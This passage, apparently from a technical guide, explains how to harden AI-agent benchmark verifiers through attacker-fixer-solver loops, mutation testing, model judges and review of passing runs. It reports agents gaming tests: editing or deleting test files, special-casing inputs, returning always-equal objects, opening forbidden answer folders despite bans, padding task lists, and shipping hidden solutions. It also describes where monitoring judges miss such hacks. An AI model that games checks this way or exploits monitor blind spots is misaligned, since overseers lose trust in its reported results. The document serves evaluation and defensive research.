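Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole procedure without some of these gates, and Claude Opus 5 then made three honest attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

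| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% |
| Repaired, with all three gates | 91.2% |
| Repaired, without replay | 87.6% |
| Repaired, without the fresh solve | 91.5% |
| Repaired, without patch review | 93.5% |
| Repaired, without any gate | 71.2% |

When no gate was used, Opus 5 solved 75 tasks at least once, down from 98 before the repairs. It passed almost every attempt at those 75, so the repairs had mostly made particular tasks impossible instead of making all of them a little harder. The honest pass rate had already fallen to 74.8% after two rounds of repair. Removing the gates made the verifiers somewhat harder to attack, but it also lowered the honest pass rate by 20 points.

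Replay was the only gate whose removal by itself clearly lowered honest passes, probably because a single fresh solve can easily miss a repair that rejects only some correct solutions. If a repair rejects one in five, a fresh correct solution still passes 80% of the time. All eleven stored solutions would pass only 9% of the time if their results were independent. One point in the table is about three attempts, so the small increases without the other two gates may be chance.

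A stored set can still miss a whole way of solving the task. In the pytorch-model-cli case described earlier, all 11 stored solutions passed, but the fresh agent's program needed a file that the repair had dropped from the output specification. Even if the stored solutions had been a random sample of honest work, 11 passes could not have ruled out a repair that rejected up to 24% of honest solutions. The fresh solve led the procedure to reject the repair before it took effect, and the next version restored the file and kept the new checks on image content.

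If the fresh agent fails, Zeng and colleagues can give another agent the verifier's source and ask it to solve the task honestly. They use the result only as feedback for the repair model. Someone writing a check could use the same comparison to find unstated requirements. If honest agents usually pass with the source and fail without it, the verifier is probably checking for a requirement missing from the instruction.

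The gates worked less well on SETA. With the repaired verifiers, honest passes fell from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5, from 94.2% to 90.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that the stored solutions came mainly from weaker models, which may not use the same methods as stronger ones. An author who expects a new model to attempt a task can reduce the risk of rejecting correct solutions by checking a few of that model's honest solutions by hand and adding the correct ones to the stored set.

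## Attacking the verifier before it is used

Stored honest solutions help an author find false rejects. To find false accepts, the author can collect submissions that should fail and check that the verifier rejects every one. The best submissions to start with are those that take the least effort to make, such as an empty file, because a verifier that accepts them is not ready for a skilled attacker.

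| Step | What to grade | Right result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution, several times | Pass | The verifier is faulty or its result varies |
| 2 | Nothing at all | Fail | Success looks the same as leaving the system alone |
| 3 | The starting code, unchanged | Fail | The assertions cover only what already worked |
| 4 | Empty files and constant answers | Fail | The comparison is too loose |
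| 5 | The reference solution with one fault added | Fail | No assertion covers the broken part |
| 6 | The output of an agent told to pass without solving the task | Fail | The agent found a fake that the author had not thought of |

Only the last step needs a language model. The reference solution comes first because a rejection is informative only if honest work passes in the same setup.

An empty submission often fails the first assertion because a file is missing. The test run may then stop before it reaches the remaining assertions, so the author should run each of them separately.

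### An agent that did nothing

The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks shows why step 2 is worth the few minutes it takes. Zhu and colleagues report that it also passed 6% of the retail tasks, again because refusing a request leaves the database in the same state as ignoring it.

The developers appear not to have fixed this in the original benchmark. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* quotes a notice in the benchmark's repository that its tasks are not updated and that users should move to the successor. Princeton University's HAL site offers a cleaned version with 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Its page *Benchmark* gives examples of why tasks were excluded, such as wrong answer keys, conflicts with the airline's policy, unclear descriptions and impossible dates. The examples don't include tasks that an idle agent can pass.

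*τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor, only partly fixes the fault. It separates four kinds of assertion, which cover the database, what the agent told the customer, the actions it had to take, and statements in plain language. A sample task in EvalScope's *tau2 bench* lists no expected actions and has one plain-language assertion, that the agent should refuse the cancellation. An agent that stays silent should fail that assertion.

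But the database comparison still can't detect the difference. *Veritas* reports 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an idle agent passes that comparison. If the evaluator doesn't also grade the plain-language assertions, the agent passes the whole task and the original fault returns. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark uses a model to grade these assertions in one domain, apparently the airline one.

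### Unchanged code and constant answers

With a separate verifier, an agent that does nothing may fail only because an expected file never arrived. The author should therefore also put the original version of each file at the path named in the output specification and grade that. For the process manager in SETA task 1301, this means submitting the faulty procmgr.py unchanged.

Giving every task the same reply can expose a loose comparison. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, many checks only look for the expected word or number somewhere in the reply. Wang and colleagues describe a reply that lists every number from 0 to 999 along with words such as "yes" and "no", which passes every such task whose answer is a small number or a yes or no. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena also accepted an empty reply on tasks where the expected answer was "N/A". A benchmark author could have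 found both faults by testing two replies, one empty and one containing every likely answer.

Trial runs with ordinary agents can reveal similar faults, particularly when the results look too good. One type of attack in CVE-Bench requires the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed the check for this attack every time in trial runs, which made Zhu and colleagues suspicious. The verifier checked only whether the server had received a request, and the agent could send one itself because it was on the same network. Once the server refused requests from outside the application, success rates fell by 10%.

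### Breaking the reference solution on purpose

A submission with a small fault is harder to catch than an empty one. In mutation testing, software engineers plant faults in a correct program to see whether its tests catch them. Someone writing a verifier can plant faults in the reference solution in the same way and check whether the verifier rejects the result.

The script that summarises web server logs, from the earlier example, is a convenient case. Here are five faults and the result of running each faulty script on the 300 generated logs:

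| Fault added to the script | Result | Case to add |
|---|---|---|
| Gives ties to the path that appears first | Rejected, because many of the logs contain ties | None |
| Leaves failed requests out of the total | Rejected | None |
| Counts codes from 450 upwards as server errors | Accepted, because no log contains a code between 404 and 500 | A log with code 499 |
| Ignores everything after line 400 | Accepted, because no log is longer | A log with several thousand lines |
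| Drops a final line that has no newline | Accepted, because every log ends with a newline | A log without a final newline |

The generated logs miss three of the five faults. An author might have thought of some of these cases from the instruction, but the line limit is easy to overlook because it comes from the generator and isn't in the instruction.

CVE-Bench had a weak check that a broken reference solution would have exposed. One attack asks a database a yes-or-no question and tells it to pause if the answer is yes, so that the delay reveals the answer. The verifier searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated agents' performance by 32.5%. If the verifier's author had moved SLEEP in a working attack to a place where it never ran, the broken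 attack would still have passed. Measuring the delay would have been a better check.

*Veritas* includes two mechanical ways to break a reference solution that is a shell script. One keeps only the first three quarters of the script, and the other removes the last line that has any effect. The shortened scripts take almost no time to make, but some still complete the task because the cut removed only a printed message, a check, or nothing of substance. A pass is then the right result, so the author has to confirm that each shortened script leaves the task unfinished.

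Correct variants that differ from the reference are just as useful to include. For τ²-bench, *Veritas* derives a set of test submissions from each task's reference actions. A verifier gets full marks if it accepts the reference and two equivalent solutions, and rejects the idle agent and every near miss. The verifier met all these conditions on 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks.

A language model can write the faults too. Zeng and colleagues describe a system at Meta that generates faulty programs that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that catch them. Each new test must pass on the original program and give the same result every time.

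### Checklist items for assertions

Wang and colleagues built the 30-item Agent-Eval Checklist from the flaws they found in benchmarks. Many items concern isolation, permissions or model judges, but the ones below apply to assertions and scoring. The tests beside them are suggestions, not part of the checklist.

| Item | A test the author can run |
|---|---|
| Require short answers to match exactly or nearly so | Submit the right answer inside a list of wrong ones |
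| Try wrong answers that the clean-up step might make match | If the verifier strips punctuation, submit −5 where the answer is 5 |
| Handle commas, currency symbols and units explicitly | Submit the right amount in the wrong currency |
| Check the format of the agent's output before using it | Submit a list where the verifier expects a number |
| Keep crashed tasks in the total | Make one submission crash and confirm that the number of tasks stays the same |
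| Check the content of the answer in every category of task | Submit a well-formed wrong answer in each category |
| Confirm that the verifier calls its validation functions | Make each function always fail and see whether the score changes |
| Run an agent that gives only empty replies | Investigate every task that scores above zero |

Wang and colleagues treat any score above zero for an empty reply as a flaw. This rule is right even for tasks where the agent should refuse, because an empty reply is not a refusal.

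They also recommend including hostile inputs in the scorer's tests. An easy way to collect these inputs is to keep every fake that has passed, so that each can be graded again whenever someone changes the verifier. They suggest that code reviewers ask of each input, "What if the agent controlled this?"

### The loop of attacker, fixer and solver

The steps so far find only the fakes that the author thinks of. In the last step, the author gives a language model the task and tells it to pass the verifier without doing the work. After each successful attack, someone has to repair the verifier and attack it again, since the repaired version may still accept other fakes.

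Zhong and colleagues automated this in June 2026 with three agents. The attacker looks for a way to pass, the fixer repairs the verifier, and the solver attempts the task honestly to make sure it is still possible. Zeng and colleagues' October version works as follows:

1. **Prepare the task.** The system moves the verifier to a separate container and confirms that an agent can still solve the task.
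2. **Attack.** The attacker receives the instruction, the verifier's source and the output specification. It has three attempts per round and can read a summary of each one that failed.
3. **Judge.** If an attempt passes, a model decides whether it was a hack. An honest solution doesn't go to the fixer.
4. **Repair.** The fixer receives the attack and some examples of honest solutions. It can change the tests, the agent's container or the output specification, but not the task instruction.
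5. **Validate.** The repair must pass the three gates described earlier, one of which is the solver's fresh attempt. If it fails, the fixer receives the reason and tries again.
6. **Repeat.** The next attack targets the repaired verifier.

The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. It can end earlier and label a task "robust" if all three attacks in a round fail to earn the reward, at least one repair has gone through, and no earlier attack earned the reward against the current version. The last condition stops three unlucky attempts from overriding an attack already known to work.

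The attacker's instructions need care because a capable model may simply solve the task instead of attacking the verifier, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in nearly half of its passing runs in the Terminal Wrench audit. Zeng and colleagues tell the attacker not to complete the task normally, and to stop and report if it finds no credible way around the verifier. They also require it to repeat an exploit before reporting it.

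When many tasks use the same verifier, one repair can protect all of them. Zhong and colleagues let the fixers for different tasks share their changes. In the final verifier for the first KernelBench task, every line that a fixer added came from work on other tasks, 13 in all. Sharing works only for common parts such as timers and test runners, because an assertion about one task's output has no use in another.

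According to Zeng and colleagues, the official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in its tasks.

### Why the attacker sees the source

The attacker is given the verifier's source, which an agent under evaluation usually can't read, because the model available for testing may be weaker than the models that later attempt the task. A weak attacker that can read the assertions can find faults that a stronger one without the source might find only by guessing. The attacker can't edit the verifier, so access to the source gives it no new way to tamper with the grading.

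Zhong and colleagues give an example from a KernelBench task on three-dimensional pooling. In 49 attempts, attackers without the verifier's source code never found that they could raise their speedup by slowing the reference program. Attackers in the loop, which could read how the verifier calculated the speedup, did this twice.

In October, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the source directly by running the whole loop on Terminal-Bench with an attacker that couldn't read it. They then had Claude Opus 5 attack the finished verifiers. Without help, Opus 5 succeeded in 25.8% of attempts when the loop's attacker had lacked the source, and in 12.1% when it had the source. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, the rates were 91.2% and 63.1%. Without the source, the loop made no further progress against Opus 5's unaided attacks after the fifth round.

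Reading the source also makes the loop run longer. The full version cost about $153 for 105 tasks, compared with about $56 for the version that didn't read the source. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra attacks and repairs, but those happened because the attacker kept finding faults.

### Fifteen rounds on Terminal-Bench

GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than any of the final attackers, ran the loop on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues used to measure separation. The table shows how often Opus 5's attacks succeeded, starting with the separated verifiers. Zeng and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, in which they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and then repaired the verifier once.

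| Verifier | No help | Given known exploits | Given the verifier's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated, no repairs | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Single repair, with the gates | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Single repair, without the gates | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |

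More than half of the improvement came in the first two rounds. After the fifth, the success rate of attacks without help fell only from 13.1% to 12.1%, a difference of about three attempts, while the success rate of attacks with the source fell by nearly ten more points. An author who can keep the source secret therefore gets most of the benefit from five rounds.

The repaired verifiers were also harder for two other models to beat. Without help, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 19.9% to 7.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 19.9% to 8.2%. With the verifier's source code, Sol's fell from 89.9% to 49.3% and Gemini's from 78.4% to 40.2%. So a weaker model can make a verifier harder for stronger models to beat, but an attacker that can read the verifier still often succeeds.

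Zeng and colleagues compare the loop's 63.1% with 72.5% for the single repair without the gates. That version passed only 83.0% of honest attempts. With the gates, the single repair passed 93.8%, but attacks with the source succeeded 83.3% of the time. The loop also used the gates, so 83.3% is the fairer comparison, and it makes the loop look better.

However, the loop cost more than the single repair, an estimated $1.45 per task compared with $0.24, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers. That is still much less than the cost of a few hours of an expert's time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computing may explain some of the difference in results. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because some faults only become visible after a repair. In the Astropy task described earlier, for example, an attacker could not have overwritten the fixer's new comparison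 function before the fixer wrote it.

The loop also helped on 155 SETA tasks, but left more of them open to attack. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 62.8% after separation to 35.1% after repair when it could not read the verifier's source, and from 95.1% to 74.2% when it could. Without reading the source, it still beat half of the repaired verifiers at least once in three attempts.

### Where repairs held

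BenchJack's results suggest that repairs last only on benchmarks that already protect their grading reasonably well. A single repair cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four of ten benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld (where agents operate a desktop computer). Wang and colleagues continued attacking and repairing these four. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were hackable on each, and BenchJack could no longer hack any tasks on WebArena or OSWorld.

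On the others, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, new attacks got around the repairs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design, because those where repairs held had strong isolation, scoring that always gives the same result for the same output, and output in a fixed structure that the verifier can read safely.

This explanation is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks for further repair because the first repair had held, so the benchmarks' success can't independently confirm that good design was the cause. SWE-bench Pro is also an awkward example because the same audit lists isolation failure among the benchmark's main flaws.

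Zeng and colleagues' comparison of the loop with and without separation is a better test because both versions used the same tasks. After the repairs, Opus 5 without help still succeeded in 33.3% of attempts when the agent and the verifier shared a container, compared with 12.1% when they were separate. With the source, the rates were 92.8% and 63.1%. If the author runs attacks before separating the verifier, the fixer will use its rounds on faults that separation would have removed.

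### How little a few failed attacks prove

The formula for random test cases also applies to attacks: if each succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no successes, known as the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
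|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 49 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three attacks in a row can fail even against a verifier that is fooled more than half the time. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three attempts in about a third of such tests.

Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 could hack 295 tasks without help before any changes, and that it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%) afterwards. This is clear evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the 201 verifiers are secure. For each verifier, the upper bound on the attack success rate is still 63%. Pooling the 603 failed attacks doesn't reduce that bound, because the researchers selected these tasks for having no successes. The average success rates over all tasks, such as 12.1% on Terminal-Bench, aren't affected by this selection.

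Many of the 201 are probably much safer than the bound suggests. On the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5's unaided successes were concentrated in 18 of the 102 tasks, which it beat in about two out of three attempts. This suggests most verifiers were either easy or fairly hard for it to beat. Three attempts can't reliably show which kind a particular verifier is.

The total also combines benchmarks with very different results. The published percentages imply that 52 of the 295 tasks came from KernelBench, and Opus 5 never succeeded unaided on any of them after the repairs. On the other two benchmarks, it failed all three attempts on 149 of 243 tasks, or 61%.

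The bound applies only to the attacker that was tested, with the information it had. On Terminal-Bench, 84 repaired verifiers withstood three unaided attacks by Opus 5, but only 29 withstood three attacks when it could read the source, so at least 55 that passed the first test failed the second. A stronger attacker can also defeat a verifier that survived earlier attacks. The loop had labelled the KernelBench averaging task robust after three failed attacks, and Opus 5 then beat it by moving the work to the CPU.

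Attempts by one model may not be independent either. If a model tries the same idea each time, three failures provide little more evidence than one, and the bound for a single attempt is 95%. Showing the attacker its earlier failures encourages it to try something else, which helps find faults but makes the attempts depend on each other. Using several models with different instructions broadens the search, but no formula can convert that into an exact number of independent attempts.

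Bringing the upper bound down to 5% for one task would take 59 independent failures, and few authors can make that many attempts on every task in a benchmark. A reasonable compromise is to make a few attempts on every task, which gives a good estimate of the average, and many more on tasks that count heavily in a score or in training. The published result should include the number of attempts, the model that made them and whether it could read the source. When a more capable model becomes available, the author can first grade the stored fakes again, which takes little work, and then have the new model attack the verifier.

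## Adding model judges and reviewing passing runs

Attackers who test a verifier before release find only the fakes they think of. For some artifacts, such as an email or a report, no exact check covers everything the task asks for. A model judge can help with both problems. It can grade an artifact as part of the verifier, or read the record of a passing run and decide whether the agent was honest. The record lists the agent's commands and their output, and sometimes its reasoning.

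When a model judge grades an artifact, its mistakes directly affect the score, and an agent in training can learn to cause them. A grading judge therefore has to be nearly perfect and should decide as little as possible. A judge that reviews passing runs only has to pick out the ones a person should read. It is useful even if it misses some hacks, and a false alarm takes that person only a few minutes to check.

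### Gaia2's verifier and the agent that fooled it

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. A program checks the order of actions, some of their timing, and values that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to. A model judge checks only the free text, using the task and an example of acceptable text.

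The paper compares this verifier with a judge that uses the same model but receives all the actions and criteria at once. People labelled the 450 test runs.

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks, with a judge for text | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the verifier accepted. The figures imply that the judge alone accepted about a third of the failing runs, while the mixed verifier accepted under 1%. Using a different model in the mixed verifier made little difference.

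Froger and colleagues used an early version of the mixed verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the only action to check is the agent's final message to the user, and the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. In one task, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most appointments. Its message contained a long tangle of template commands and no name, but the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a second judge check, on message style, that applied to every task. This stopped the hack in later experiments.

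The added check still relies on a model's judgment, so other kinds of text might get past it. Since the right answer here is a name, the task could ask for it in a separate field, and the verifier could check that field for an exact match before the judge runs. In general, a judge's approval should count only if every exact check has passed.

### One wrong number in 38 documents

Exact checks can be just as lax. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers for agents that operate office software. They work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells this kind of training data. They had coding models write 603 verifier programs, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. For 38 tasks in fields such as finance and law, they then corrupted the most important number in the finished document.

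None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged the failed item with many others. Planting a fault in the reference solution, as suggested earlier, would have revealed this problem in all 38.

Shi and colleagues recommend combining item scores with a hard gate:

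score = *g* · Σ *wᵢcᵢ*

Here *g* is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise, *cᵢ* is the score on item *i*, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. If a memo has 50 equally weighted items and only the profit figure is wrong, the weighted average alone is 98%, but if the profit figure is an essential fact, the memo scores zero because *g* is 0.

Their judge was unreliable in other ways. It scored three identical copies of one output 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It gave only 0.5 to a financial memo they knew was perfect. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had left out the charts, yet the judge marked the chart items as correct while writing that it couldn't verify them. Once a vision model read the charts, the memo scored 0.98, and the judge could catch a real error in another model's memo, where a chart showed a loss as a gain.

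An author who uses a judge should therefore read the exact input the judge receives. It also helps to let the judge answer "cannot tell" and to treat that answer as a fault in the grading software.

Shi and colleagues also report that their programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. This figure leaves out the items the judge failed, so it doesn't show whether the programs accept bad work.

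### When a judge may set the score

According to Bercovich, the Terminal-Bench 3 rubric allows a model judge only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and only if the author can show that the verifier essentially never makes a mistake. The author could do this by showing that several different models always reach the same verdict.

Agreement between two model judges is limited evidence that a verdict is right, because they can both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether agents had cheated. The two agreed on 93.6% of runs. Of the runs they agreed on, 23 also had a human label, and the judges' verdict matched it in 18. The sample was small and targeted disputed cases, so it doesn't estimate the judges' overall accuracy.

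An author who wants to meet the Terminal-Bench condition therefore needs human labels too. By the formula used earlier for failed attacks, a judge that rejects all 59 faulty artifacts in a test could still have a false accept rate of 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 faulty artifacts, all rejected. Few authors will label that many for one task. It is usually easier to rewrite the task so that a program can check the result, and to keep the judge for qualities such as whether an email answers the question it replies to.

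### EvilGenie's comparison of detectors

For reviewing finished runs, the best-known comparison comes from Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard contest-programming problems, each in a folder with test files that the agent could read and edit. They then compared three ways of detecting hacks with human review:

- **Held-out tests** flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one of up to ten that the agent had not seen.
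- **Model judges** read the problem and the final program, without the record of the run.
- **Edit detection** flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.

The judges did best. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-4.1 made no known errors and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. But the set contained only 12 hacks, and nobody read every unflagged program, so we can't rank the better judges from these results. Edit detection mostly flagged Gemini for deleting the test script after its correct program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

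Held-out tests flagged 14 programs. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a rare case. The held-out tests also missed hacks that had failed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to detection once a judge is in use.

Hidden cases are still needed for scoring, because a score depends on whether the program is right and not on whether the agent was honest:

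| Submitted program | Held-out tests as a hack detector | Held-out tests as part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers that fail some visible tests | Miss the hack | Not needed, because the program already fails |
| Stored answers that pass only the visible tests | Catch the hack | Correctly fail the program |
| An honest program that is too slow | Raise a false alarm | Correctly fail the program |
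| A heuristic that passes every test | Miss it | Wrongly pass the program |

On the problems with a clear right answer, no program with stored answers passed all the held-out tests. One run that passed them counts as a hack because Gemini had edited the test script, but its program was correct. Three heuristics also passed all of them, and the fix for those is a wider range of hidden cases.

The comparison still rests on agents from 2025. In May 2026, Gabor and colleagues added results for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they checked those with only a GPT-5 judge, not the held-out tests. Roth and colleagues ran EvilGenie on four 2026 models but didn't compare detectors. Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier to judge than a long session in a large codebase.

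### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires runs in which we already know whether the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates them by making the tests contradict the instruction. One version changes a single expected value, so that a test requires 3 where the instruction implies 2. The other adds a second test that contradicts an existing one. The instruction tells the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes has almost certainly cheated.

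A model wrote the contradictions, and some were faulty. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran each altered test on the original fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped the test if either version passed. That removed 8.8% of the changed values and 3.4% of the added tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems with the same kind of change. Some agents edited the tests. Others special-cased the test input, counted calls so that the same input could produce two different outputs, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. The rates of 78% to 100% quoted earlier for four 2026 models come from the same benchmark.

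Passing doesn't quite prove that an agent was dishonest. When the researchers hid the tests, the few agents that still passed mostly seemed to have written general code that happened to allow for the odd result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 broke an explicit rule by reversing a faulty test, but it reported the change in its summary.

Letting agents stop and report a faulty task also seems to be an easy way to reduce cheating. When GPT-5 had this option, its cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. An author can offer this option in any task, and the reports will help find false rejects.

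### Planted files with an alarm

Roth and colleagues get certain labels from the monitored admin folder described earlier. They ran five agents with increasingly specific warnings:

| Model | No warning | "Avoid vulnerabilities" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
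| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. For most models, a hint about the kind of leak worked far better than a general request to behave. Even after a precise ban on reading the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts inside it, reasoning that running them might be allowed.

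In the runs with the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so a reviewer can't skip to the end. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the method in text games. Agents that kept their memory from one game to the next almost always hacked again after doing it once, which is a reason to keep reading after finding one hack.

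Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on both tests, GLM-5.2 hacked most often when the shortcut was a planted file and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. An author testing a judge should therefore use runs of both kinds. If a run is flagged for opening a planted file, the agent certainly opened something it shouldn't have, but an unflagged run may contain some other hack.

### What judges miss

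*ImpossibleBench* tested two judges on its labelled runs. On contest problems, the judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

Opus 4 failed to flag a run in which the task was to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings. The agent first wrote a correct fix that preferred the new name. When the altered test failed, it switched the preference back to the old name and called this backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also found that judges trusted the agent's own account and tended to dismiss hollow implementations as poor engineering. Judges that reached correct verdicts usually quoted the code used to cheat.

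A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the run record and the result for 40 runs, but no information about how the score was produced. The model was right 36.4% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A judge needs the verifier's source as well, to see which actions could have affected the score.

Unfamiliar hacks are the hardest to detect. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score for the share it has completed. The agent could raise that score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete. A program with two rules caught all 14 attempts to do so and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acting as a judge, caught nine of the attempts, also with one false alarm.

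Kezendirane then scripted 30 runs with a trick that neither the rules nor the judge's instructions mentioned. The agent added extra orders to the list and completed them, which raised the share. Gemini usually described this accurately but flagged none of the 30 runs, even though its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. A smaller judge, tested on 25 of those runs, flagged them all, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. A reviewer should check that the events a judge cites are in the record.

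### How many flags are real

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if hacks are rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding runs. The best of them, Kimi K2.5, caught 87.1% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the honest runs. With those rates, a judge that reads 1,000 passing runs would produce roughly these results:

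| Hacks among 1,000 passing runs | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 47 | 9% |
| 20 | 17 | 46 | 27% |
| 200 | 174 | 38 | 82% |

In the first two rows, setting every flagged run to zero would therefore punish mostly honest work. A person has to confirm the flags. At 20 hacks per thousand runs, that means reading 63 runs instead of 1,000.

*FrogNano* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement in which simple rules flag suspicious runs and a judge then discards the false alarms. The judge's instructions include a warning that most flagged runs are legitimate. A hack that the rules miss never reaches the judge, so someone looking for new kinds of hacks should give the judge every passing run.

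### Terminal-Bench's policy and Poolside's layers

Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing run that a developer submits to its 2.0 leaderboard. An agent judge reads every record, and developers can challenge its findings. A run scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, for instance by finding a solution online, but Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission if the developer alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about the tasks.

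The policy followed several incidents. One agent, OpenBlock's OB-1, carried encrypted solutions in its program, and the company later apologised. Another submission uploaded the tests along with the agent, which its developer called an accident. Either would be hard to catch with a verifier that checks only the final artifacts.

Adams and colleagues at Poolside explain why such review has to continue after a repair. After each of the blocks described earlier, their agents turned to another source of solutions. The team concludes that no benchmark design can stop this while the agent has network access, which seems right for tasks that need the open web.

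Adams and colleagues are building judges to detect the hacks they already know about, and acknowledge that these judges won't find new ones. To find new hacks, they rely on people and review agents that keep reading samples of runs. The review agents found some of the hacks they describe. They also found that small improvements to the software for viewing runs made people much better at spotting problems.

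### A routine for reviewing passing runs

An author or benchmark team can combine these methods as follows:

1. **Save the evidence.** For every passing run, keep the record, the artifacts, each assertion's result and a log of network requests.
2. **Run the exact detectors.** Search for edits to protected files, access to answer files and downloads of known solutions.
3. **Ask a judge about every passing run.** Give it the instruction and the verifier's source, and ask what satisfied each assertion. It should quote the command or code, and treat everything the agent wrote as evidence and never as instructions.
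4. **Have a person read the flagged runs.** The person should also read a random sample of the others.
5. **Write down each confirmed fake.** One sentence should state what the check accepted and why.
6. **Repair and retest.** The saved fake must now fail, and the stored honest solutions must still pass.
7. **Grade the saved artifacts again.** Other runs may have used the same fake.

The random sample in step 4 provides an estimate of how many hacks the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 63 of 1,000 passing runs and a person confirms that 17 are hacks. The person also reads 100 of the 937 unflagged runs and finds one hack. That suggests about nine hacks among the unflagged runs and 26 in total. The estimate is rough because one hack in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a rate of nearly 5%, or 44 hacks among the unflagged runs.

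The sentence in step 5 usually points to the new assertion. For the Gaia2 message, the sentence would be "the judge accepted a message that names nobody", so the new assertion compares the name. For Kezendirane's padded list, it would be "the score counted orders that the task didn't ask for", so the repaired check calculates the share from the original list.

Some fakes need a different repair. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to write two financial risk reports, but it copied them word for word from an answer file it had found. Whenever an agent finds an answer like this, the author has to remove the file and run the agents again.

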